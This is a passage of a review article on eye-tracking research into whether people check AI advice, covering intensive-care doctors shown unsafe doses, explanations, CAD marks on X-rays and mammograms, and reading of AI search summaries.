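Rereading is also hard to interpret. People return to a passage or part of an image to resolve an ambiguity, but also because it is eye-catching or they have forgotten it. In one study that Brunyé and colleagues describe, novice pathologists returned to conspicuous but irrelevant regions nearly three times as often as experts did.

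A wider pupil can be a sign of effort, but it doesn't show what the effort is for. In one of Mumaw and Billman's examples of people looking at one thing while attending to another, a pilot may stare at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. The pupil also takes about a second to respond, and by then the person may have made several more fixations.

Recall questions come closest to testing what a person took in, though their timing and content matter. If the question comes after the task, a wrong answer may only mean that the person has forgotten. Mumaw and Billman describe a method that instead briefly hides the display during the task and asks for the current value of a reading. But people who expect these interruptions may monitor the display to answer the questions, which changes the behaviour under study.

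The question should also have an answer that people can't work out from the advice. If the aid's diagnosis had been right, the three students who said the nitrogen flow was normal would have been correct even if they hadn't taken in the reading. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the person used the information, since one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

### Why a missing look is stronger evidence

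In a study of lung CT scans by Rubin and colleagues (2015), which Diagnostic Imaging and Health Imaging reported, radiologists each looked near 86 to 143 of the 157 nodules and recognised 47% (47 of 100) to 83% (103 of 124) of those. But 990 of the 992 nodules they correctly detected were within 50 pixels of a point they had looked at. Correct detection was therefore very unlikely without a look nearby, though such a look left considerable doubt about whether the radiologist had recognised the nodule. Radiologists may have noticed some nodules in their peripheral vision and then looked at them, which would make detection without a nearby look even rarer.

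The same asymmetry applies to checking advice, under certain conditions. Suppose that half of an AI's users verify a piece of advice and half do not. Nearly everyone who verifies it looks at the evidence, but 60% of those who don't verify it look too, out of habit or because their eyes pass over it. This figure is invented but plausible, since 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment (61%) had opened all the necessary data. The table shows how likely it is that a user verified the advice, depending on whether the tracker recorded a look at the evidence:

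| Situation | Recorded look among those who verify | Recorded look among those who don't | Chance of verification after a recorded look | Chance of verification after no recorded look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is new and necessary | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Same, but the tracker misses one in ten users' looks | 88% | 54% | 62% | 20% |
| Many users already know the evidence | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
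| Few users look without a reason | 98% | 10% | 91% | 2% |

In the first row, a recorded look raises the chance of verification from 50% to only 62%, while no recorded look lowers it to 5%. The second row shows how quickly missing data weakens the inference from no recorded look. In the third row, neither result changes the chance of verification much, because many users can verify the advice from memory.

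The evidence a user reads also has to be what settles the question. A user can skip most of a contract and still verify the advice by reading the one clause that decides the matter, but reading everything except that clause does not verify it. An area of interest drawn around the whole contract would not show whether the user read that clause.

In the last row, a look is also strong evidence of verification. Putting the evidence behind a click, so that people open it only if they want to check something, may not be enough to create this situation. Manzey and colleagues' students had to click for every reading, and many of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened them all. The researchers had told them to check each diagnosis, and some may have kept clicking after they stopped paying attention to the readings.

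## Do people look harder at wrong advice and at its explanations?

The engineering students who caught their aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. If people generally look harder at bad advice, this gives them some protection. Designers also hope explanations will help, because a user who can see why the AI recommended something may spot what is wrong with it. Eye-tracking experiments provide fairly good evidence that people notice bad advice when it is extreme or conflicts with an answer they already have, but much weaker evidence that explanations help them reject it.

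### Doctors who saw an unsafe dose

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each doctor wore eye-tracking glasses and treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a vital signs monitor and a paper chart, and an experimenter played the nurse. The doctor assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change their own.

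The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four of each doctor's six patients came with safe advice, always including the first. The other two came with advice to give far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. Around every recommendation, the screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the AI rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, in words
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
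- the five pieces of patient data that had influenced the recommendation most
- the three training examples that had influenced the AI most

Doctors made 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 compared with 704 when it was safe (p = .002). Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of this increase to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the difference was not significant. Judging from the confidence intervals around these averages, the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 40 extra fixations, an increase of more than half. The experiment was too small to show whether doctors looked more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

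A fixation count also rises when a decision takes longer. A doctor who was wondering how to tell the nurse that the AI was wrong might keep looking at the screen without examining it any more closely.

The researchers measured how far the advice moved each dose:

Influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Influence measures how far a doctor moves from their first dose towards the advised one, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it. If a doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice to give 300 and settles on 150, the influence is 50/200, or 0.25. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong evidence that influence was correlated with the number of fixations or with blink rate, for either drug or either kind of advice.

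### How often the doctors stopped it

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions from the same experiment. The experiment had 38 participants, but the glasses and calibration worked for only 19, and the 2024 paper analyses their gaze. The 2025 paper gives nearly identical fixation counts (960 and 700) because they come from the same recordings, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Senior doctors made up 55% of participants but only 32% of those with gaze data, so the gaze results mostly describe junior doctors.

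The doctors could clearly tell unsafe advice from safe advice. After each case, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe advice to 92%.

The researchers made these errors extreme, and therefore easy to notice, because they wanted a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. They would expect doctors to find borderline doses harder to judge. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors who had stopped the advice then agreed to let it through.

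The doctors did not look at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no sign that the doctors wanted to find out why the advice might be unsafe. But the doctors had examined the patient and chosen a dose just before the AI's recommendation appeared, so they could compare an extreme dose with their own from memory and had little need to read the chart again. Doctors who saw the recommendation first might have looked at the chart more.

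### Why surprise can look like error detection

People may look longer at wrong advice even if they can't tell that it is wrong. They only need to notice that it differs from what they expected. Suppose that a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions and would get 80 right alone, while the AI gets 90 right, and that their mistakes are independent:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right alone | 72 cases, they agree | 8 cases, they disagree |
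| User wrong alone | 18 cases, they disagree | 2 cases, they agree |

Suppose also that the user takes a second look whenever the AI disagrees with them. They will look again at 8 of the 10 wrong answers (80%) and 18 of the 90 right ones (20%), so an eye-tracking experiment would find much more looking at wrong advice. But the AI is right in 18 of the 26 cases in which the user looks again. If the user always keeps their own answer, they get 80 right, compared with 90 if they always follow the AI. The second look helps them only if it lets them tell which of the two answers is wrong.

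This user also has no reason to look again in the two cases where they and the AI make the same mistake. In practice, there would usually be more than two such cases, because a blurry scan or an ambiguous contract can mislead both the user and the AI.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, measured gaze during disagreements of this kind. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged whether 16 images of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They first saw only a real classifier's diagnosis of each image. Later they judged the same images with explanations that named the features behind the diagnosis and showed where they were.

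| Average fixations per image | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made 38% more fixations when they disagreed with the AI's diagnosis than when they agreed with it if the AI gave no explanation, and 36% more if it did. About two-thirds of them used a webcam and the others used a dedicated tracker. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, the webcam recorded fewer than half as many fixations as the dedicated tracker, but both groups made more fixations when they disagreed.

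These comparisons include cases where the AI was right and the dermatologist was wrong, so they show a response to disagreement, not to error. The disagreement may not have caused the extra looking. A difficult image can lead to both more fixations and more disagreement, and a dermatologist who examines an image for longer may find a reason to reject the AI's diagnosis.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar pattern without eye-tracking. Participants recorded their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and their attention to the explanations depended on how surprising the AI's output was. The doctors in the intensive-care experiment had also just chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation would surprise nearly all of them.

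### Did the explanations help?

The intensive-care experiment can't show whether explanations help doctors reject unsafe advice, because every recommendation came with explanations. A fair test would need a group of doctors who saw the same advice without them.

Each patient's explanation was also the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. An explanation can expose a mistake if it shows, for instance, that the AI gave great weight to an irrelevant measurement. Here, it listed the same influential measurements for both doses, so studying it would have done little to help the doctors tell a safe dose from an unsafe one. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an experiment that tests safe and unsafe advice, each with a good explanation, a poor one and none. They also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation,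 regardless of the explanation's quality.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of the four types of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at each. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about .46 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link.

Doctors rated the training examples by far the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 out of 4, but looked at them the most relative to the space they took up. The examples received 6.1 times the gaze expected by chance, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 times for the others. They also contained a lot of text, which takes longer to read than a chart. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't evaluate explanations by self-report alone. The same result suggests that they shouldn't rely on gaze alone either, since a long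 look may only mean that an explanation was slow to read.

### Explanations that send people back to the evidence

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared people with and without explanations in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and scripted the AI's advice to be wrong for six of the 24 X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card listing which region to inspect and what to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card added no diagnosis or confidence score.

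When the advice was wrong, the card's effect on gaze was clear, but its effect on decisions was not:

| With wrong advice | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Moves of gaze between the advice and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Each group had 28 people, who each saw six wrong recommendations, so these percentages are about 86 and 95 rejections out of 168. Even if we treat all the decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +16 percentage points. Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis. Someone guessing at random in a yes-or-no task would reject half of the wrong recommendations, and neither group did much better than that.

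People with the card were also less likely to accept wrong advice without any recorded checking (31.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% without it). But this comparison favours the card, because opening it counted as checking and the other group had no card to open.

Both groups moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray more when the advice was wrong. This might be because they noticed a conflict, but each X-ray always came with the same advice, so the six with wrong advice may have been harder to read. Han and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but their rating of it was rough, so the adjustment may not have removed the problem.

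Explanations can also draw people's eyes away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that suggests changes to a hospital's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off. Sixteen ward managers and nurses used the software with and without short explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing". With explanations, the median share of dwell time on the advice panel rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the median share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

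Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to verify the advice against the plan. The explanations also gave people more to read in the advice panel, which would shift the shares in the same direction. On average, people accepted 4.44 of the six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and were about equally confident in both cases. The number accepted doesn't show whether people could pick out the bad suggestions.

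The kind of explanation probably accounts for some of the difference between these two studies. A card that says where to look on an X-ray is of little use to someone who doesn't look at the X-ray, whereas a person can read and accept "reduction of overstaffing" without looking at the plan. But the tasks and participants also differed, and no experiment here directly compares the two kinds of explanation.

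The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them (p = .013). Thirty-four did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. However, they always judged the images without explanations first and then saw the same images again with them, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

A gain in accuracy can also come entirely from people accepting more right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people override wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the explanations more often also reported relying on the AI more, though the correlation was small (r = .26). If an AI is usually right, explanations that make users more willing to agree with it will improve their average accuracy without making them better at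 catching its mistakes.

### When the highlight marks the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) separated the effects of right and wrong explanations by simulating inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants saw a message with a simulated AI's verdict on whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars was faulty, then had up to five seconds to inspect the mould and decide for themselves. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI reported one. 70% of the AI's outputs were right.

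Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. The second used only the type of fault that had been hardest to see in the first:

| What the AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes | Looked at the fault without boxes | Looked at the fault with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and marked the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Reported a fault but marked the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
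| Missed a fault, so showed no box | 43.1% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% | – | – |

The differences in the first two rows are large and statistically significant, while those in the last two are not. Because the AI usually marked the right place, the boxes cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. The first experiment had the same pattern with smaller effects, such as boxes in the wrong place raising errors from 17.2% to 27.4%.

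The recordings show how a misplaced box caused errors. People looked inside it, saw an intact bar, and then searched the rest of the mould for only 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes. They therefore looked at the real fault less often, and in more than half of these trials they declared the mould intact. The AI had correctly advised that the mould was faulty, but participants rejected this advice because they had checked its explanation and found the explanation wrong. Someone who accepted the advice without looking at the chocolate would have made no errors in these trials.

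When the bar inside the box was intact, there was still an even chance of a fault elsewhere in the mould, because the AI put a box in the wrong place on a faulty mould as often as it put one on an intact mould. The participants didn't know these proportions. Müller and colleagues suggest that people may have misunderstood how such highlights work, or may have been trying to save time, since checking one box is much quicker than searching 81 bars. Most people did some searching, and the time they spent on it varied gradually from person to person.

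The harm from misplaced boxes may be smaller or larger in real work. Two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than most inspectors would see, and the participants came from a university's volunteer pool. Any irregularity in the chocolate counted as a fault, so participants did not have to judge whether an irregularity was serious, as doctors often must.

When the AI missed a fault, nothing drew people's attention to its mistake. They had not inspected the mould beforehand, so they had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, and a report that the chocolate was fine did not stand out. With the highlighting system on, they looked at the fault in 68.4% of these trials but correctly reported it in only 49.1%. So in at least 19% of these trials, they looked at the broken bar and still accepted the AI's verdict that the mould was intact.

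## How do AI marks on medical images change where radiologists look?

Marks on medical images can lead radiologists to signs of disease or away from them, as the red boxes on the chocolate moulds could with faults. Hospitals have long used computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which boxes or circles places on a scan that may show disease. In the two main eye-tracking studies of such marks, radiologists looked longer at the lesions when they had the AI's help. The studies differ on whether radiologists then search more or less of the rest of the image.

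Radiology suits eye-tracking because the evidence is a stationary image. A biopsy or years of follow-up can often establish whether a patient had cancer, and researchers know where it was on the image, so they can check whether a radiologist looked at the tumour. They can also measure search coverage, the share of an organ that came close to the centre of the radiologist's gaze.

AI marks make it harder to tell whether a radiologist is looking at the advice or the evidence. An advice panel sits beside the image, but a box is drawn on top of it, so a fixation inside the box falls on both the advice and the evidence. Fixations outside the boxes are easier to interpret because they fall only on the image, though an unmarked area still conveys some advice, since radiologists know the AI would have marked anything it found suspicious.

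### Marks from the start or after a first reading

AI marks can appear as soon as the image opens (concurrent display) or only after radiologists have searched it unaided (sequential display). Sequential display resembles the procedure in the decide-first experiments. Some systems let radiologists choose when to turn the marks on.

Concurrent marks attract the eyes quickly. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a study in which 42 people watched videos that moved through the inside of the colon. They typically looked at the polyp after 0.48 seconds with a mark and 0.58 seconds without one, and they identified 87% of polyps when marks were shown and 74% when they were not. Polyps soon leave the screen in these videos, so a mark could also make the viewer miss an unmarked polyp that is visible at the same time. The study could not test this because each video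 contained only one polyp.

Sequential display shows the AI's marks only after radiologists have searched the image themselves, so the marks can't direct where they look during that first search. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane, 2026) advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and describes this as the easiest way to avoid anchoring on its answer. But radiologists who know that marks will follow may search less carefully the first time. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with non-experts designed to look for this problem.

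### Three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tested concurrent display with three radiologists, who had 11, 5 and 1 years of experience. Each read the same 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes and then without them at least two weeks later. Of these X-rays, 120 contained a single nodule or larger mass.

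The researchers placed the boxes themselves to simulate an AI with 80% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it detects) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). Of the 120 X-rays with a lesion, 96 had a box on the lesion, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box in the wrong place. Of the 60 X-rays without a lesion, 12 had a box on something that people often mistake for one, such as overlapping ribs. The radiologists knew the AI's supposed sensitivity and specificity.

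Gaze changed in the same direction for all three radiologists when the box was correct:

| Median, without boxes → with boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time (s) | 10.2 → 14.6 | 4.4 → 5.2 | 8.6 → 13.2 |
| Time to first look at the lesion (s) | 1.9 → 1.0 | 2.7 → 1.8 | 1.4 → 0.7 |
| Time looking at the lesion (s) | 1.2 → 2.2 | 0.4 → 1.1 | 1.3 → 3.3 |
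| Length of gaze path (pixels) | 5,706 → 8,459 | 2,308 → 2,764 | 4,782 → 8,383 |
| Lung area covered | 68.0% → 85.5% | 46.8% → 52.9% | 62.4% → 73.9% |

The radiologists took an estimated 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray with boxes and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lesion quickly and then checking it thoroughly.

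The order of the sessions weakens this interpretation. All the radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first, so they may have read faster the second time from practice or loss of interest. That could explain some or all of the differences in reading time and coverage. It is less likely to explain why they looked at the lesion earlier with boxes, because practice should have helped them find lesions sooner in the second session.

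Their decisions differed much more than their gaze did. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Correct readings, without boxes → with boxes | X-rays | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, correct box | 96 | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Lesion, no box | 12 | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Lesion, box in the wrong place | 12 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
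| No lesion, false box | 12 | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| No lesion, no box | 48 | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |
| All | 180 | 138 → 143 | 133 → 146 | 130 → 147 |

Radiologist 2 mostly followed the boxes, finding 95 of the 96 correctly boxed lesions but only 2 of the 24 that the AI had missed. Without boxes, the same radiologist found 16 of those 24. Radiologist 2's total score still rose from 133 to 146 with boxes, because most of the advice was right. Someone who followed the boxes every time would have scored 144, about the same as each of the three radiologists scored with boxes.

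Radiologist 1 found 17 of the 24 unmarked lesions in the session with boxes and 14 in the session without. But this radiologist also reported lesions on 13 of the 48 healthy, unmarked X-rays in the session with boxes and on 3 in the session without. Some of the extra lesions found with boxes may therefore reflect a greater willingness to report anything suspicious.

The study shows that boxes may coincide with large changes in gaze and that one radiologist may depend on them far more than another, but three readers are too few to estimate how radiologists in general respond. The paper reports p-values below .001 for all five gaze measures, but these come from 247 pairs of readings by the same three people. If boxes had no consistent effect and each person's gaze was equally likely to change in either direction, all three would change in the same direction one time in four.

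Matsumoto and colleagues also restricted their main gaze analysis to correct boxes. Radiologist 2's gaze covered slightly more of the lungs when the X-rays had correct boxes than when they had none, but this result doesn't show how the radiologist searched X-rays where the AI had missed the lesion.

### Less of the breast, more of the lesion

A larger study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), found that coverage fell with AI. Twelve radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read the images both with and without a commercial AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

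| Average | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Time to first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | .13 |

With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the cancers, in about the same total time. The area under the curve clearly improved. This is the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. The changes in sensitivity and specificity were too small to rule out chance.

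The marks did not lead the radiologists to look at the cancer any sooner, perhaps because of how the system displayed them. According to *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, the radiologists turned on the marks themselves. They tended to look over more of the breast before doing so and then concentrated on the marked regions. Many had probably already seen the lesion by the time a mark appeared on it, whereas the radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study had the boxes in view from the start.

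Coverage rose in one study and fell in the other. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the type of image and the task. The order of Matsumoto's sessions may also explain the difference, and the two teams measured coverage differently. Display timing does not obviously explain it, since we would expect early marks to narrow the search more than later ones.

Gommers and colleagues counted the area within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted those that the gaze path crossed, with a margin of about 1.1 degrees. Their measure includes squares that the eyes passed over during a saccade, when people take in very little. The margin also affects the result, because a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees has about five times the area of one with a radius of 1.1. The 9.5% and the 85.5% therefore don't show that one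 group searched more thoroughly than the other.

### Efficient search or missed lesions?

Looking at less of an image is efficient if radiologists skip only healthy tissue, but harmful if they skip lesions the AI missed. This concern predates current AI systems. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of people without radiology training during a search task and showed that marks can make people search unmarked regions less. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass on a mammogram if it lay outside the mark.

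The reduced coverage in Gommers and colleagues' study looks efficient on average, because the radiologists did not find fewer cancers. But we can learn little from the average about cancers that the AI missed, and there were probably few of them. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with its help.

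The radiologists also read more quickly when the AI rated a mammogram as low risk. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured them. This saves time when the AI is right, but if it misses a cancer and gives the mammogram a low score, the radiologist may hurry through a case that needs a careful search.

To separate the benefit of marks from their cost, we need detection rates for marked and unmarked lesions. Let s be the share of lesions that the AI marks correctly, G the gain in detection of those lesions, and H the loss for the ones it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is then

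s × G − (1 − s) × H

For Radiologist 2 in the chest X-ray study, G was 16.7 percentage points (from 79 to 95 of 96 lesions) and H was 58.3 (from 16 to 2 of 24). With s at 0.8, overall sensitivity rose by 13.3 − 11.7, or about 1.7 points. With the boxes, the radiologist found 16 more of the lesions the AI marked, but 14 fewer of those it didn't mark. If G and H stayed the same, an AI that marked fewer than about 78% of lesions would have lowered this radiologist's sensitivity.

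These rates show whether there was harm, but gaze at the unmarked lesions is needed to show how it came about. Radiologists seldom detect a lesion without looking near it, so the share they find is roughly the share they look at multiplied by the share of those that they report. Suppose that radiologists find 72 of 100 unmarked lesions when they work without AI, and only 40 when the AI has marked other places:

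| | Lesions looked at | Reported, of those looked at | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90 | 80% | 72 |
| With AI, narrower search | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| With AI, more dismissals | 90 | 44% | 40 |

The second row describes search errors in Kundel's classification, and the third describes recognition or decision errors. Sequential display might help with the narrower search, because radiologists would look over the whole image before they saw any marks. It would help less with lesions that radiologists notice and then dismiss because the AI has not marked them, since radiologists might still drop those findings after seeing the marks.

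Brunyé and colleagues describe satisfaction of search, an old idea that radiologists stop searching once they have found one lesion. In later work covered by their review, finding one lung nodule did not make radiologists worse at detecting others, but it did change how willing they were to report them.

### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured detection and gaze for cancers that a commercial AI had missed. Ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with the AI's marks. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

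This is strong evidence that readers found fewer of these cancers in the session with AI, though automation bias may not be the whole explanation. In the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers also raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case with three marks, two scored at 35 out of 100 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or the readers may have become more reluctant to report anything in the second session. General reluctance would also reduce detection of the cancers that the AI marked correctly, whereas automation bias should not.

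The change in gaze was much smaller than the change in detection. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.47 fixations a second without AI and 0.44 with it, a fall of about 6%. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. They found no such change when the AI was right, which makes practice or boredom a less likely cause.

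If readers had also looked at the missed cancers 6% less often, and had reported the same share of those they looked at, we would expect sensitivity to fall from 71% to about 66%. The actual fall to 39% would then come mostly from cancers that readers looked at and didn't report. But fixations at one spot can fall much more than the rate for the whole case. The fixation count also seems to leave out much of the looking, since fixations of about half a second at this rate would fill only a quarter of the reading time. To tell whether readers searched less widely or dismissed more of the cancers they looked at, researchers would need to report how often each reader looked at each missed cancer, with and without the AI.

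The balance could also differ in everyday screening, where 1% of women or fewer have cancer. Half of the women in Gommers and colleagues' study had cancer, as did two-thirds of those in Taib and colleagues'. People search less persistently when they rarely find anything. In an experiment that Brunyé and colleagues describe, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing targets fell from half to 1%. In screening, radiologists might stop looking early both because they expect a healthy image and because the AI hasn't marked anything.

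## What does gaze show when the AI's output is text or code?

A radiologist reading a mammogram with AI marks sees the advice and the evidence on one screen, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often sees only the advice. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice they must give before moving out, and the chatbot answers, "Two months, because yours is a rolling tenancy." The evidence is the tenancy agreement, which may be in another browser tab or in a drawer. The recommendation and the reason for it are in the same sentence, so an eye tracker can hardly separate a look at one from a look at the other. If the chatbot adds three paragraphs about tenancy law, the tenant will probably look at the answer for longer, whatever they think of it.

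These problems affect eye-tracking studies of search summaries, health answers and code suggestions. The studies show fairly well how much people look at the AI's output, but much less well whether they check it.

### Measuring how people read generated text

Dividing looking time by the number of words corrects for length but can hide how people read. If the tenant spends 15 seconds on a 60-word answer and 48 seconds on a 240-word one, the longer answer gets more total time but less time per word (200 milliseconds instead of 250). The tenant may have skimmed the whole longer answer, or read most of it carefully and ignored the end.

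Researchers can distinguish these cases by giving each sentence its own area of interest and separating the first reading from later returns. A tenant who goes back to "two months" after reading about exceptions may have begun to doubt the answer, or may be memorising it. With sentence-sized areas, even a good laboratory eye tracker can assign a look to the line above or below, because a line of text on a monitor is often about half a centimetre high.

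Generated text also moves. Scrolling shifts it out of any area of interest fixed to the screen, so the software must add the scrolling distance to each gaze position. Suppose a programmer has scrolled down 1,200 pixels in a file with lines 20 pixels high, and looks at a point 310 pixels below the top of the editor window. That point is 1,510 pixels into the file, on line 76. If a code assistant then inserts 12 lines further up, the same code moves to line 88, so the software must track the code itself rather than its line number.

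*gazel* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents software that links gaze to pieces of source code while programmers scroll, switch between files and edit. In simulations, the part that runs in the code editor was over 99% accurate, even with more than 1,000 gaze samples a second. That figure does not include the eye tracker's own error.

When text appears gradually, gaze time also needs to be corrected for how long each part was visible. If a chatbot takes 20 seconds to write an answer and the user reads for another 10, the first paragraph may be visible for 30 seconds and the last for only 10. Six seconds on the first paragraph is then a fifth of the time it was visible, while four seconds on the last is two-fifths. A slow chatbot can also set the reader's pace, because the reader's eyes may rest on the newest word while waiting for the next.

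If the answer cites sources, researchers can record whether the user opens one and whether they look at the passage that settles the question. This is the closest equivalent to looking at the evidence on a fixed display, though opening a source doesn't prove that the user compared it with the answer.

### AI summaries above search results

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary links on many search pages. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 36 people, mostly young and highly educated, as they used copies of such pages. Each person did ten tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity in a year. For each task, they read a short scenario, clicked a link that ran a prepared search, and looked at the page and any results they opened until they felt they had what they needed.

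| Average per person | AI summary | Ten ordinary results | First result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation time per page | 27.3 s | 14.8 s | – |
| Fixation time per word | 170 ms | 34 ms | 99.5 ms |

People spent nearly twice as long looking at the summary as at all ten results together, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. Per word, they looked at the summary five times as long as at the whole list, but only 1.7 times as long as at the first result. The difference is larger for the whole list partly because people never reached many of the words further down.

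People spent 170 milliseconds a word on the summary and 34 on the results. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, or 250 milliseconds a word, that is roughly enough time to read two-thirds of the summary once and a seventh of the results. People therefore seem to have read much of the summary and only sampled the results.

The summary's position at the top of the page explains some of this attention. Only 44% of the page was visible without scrolling, but that part received about 80% of the total fixation time. Fixations lasted 232 milliseconds on average in both parts, so mean fixation duration would not have shown the difference. Position probably doesn't explain all of the attention, because an earlier study that Allawati and colleagues cite found that people looked at the first search result more than at the advertisements above it.

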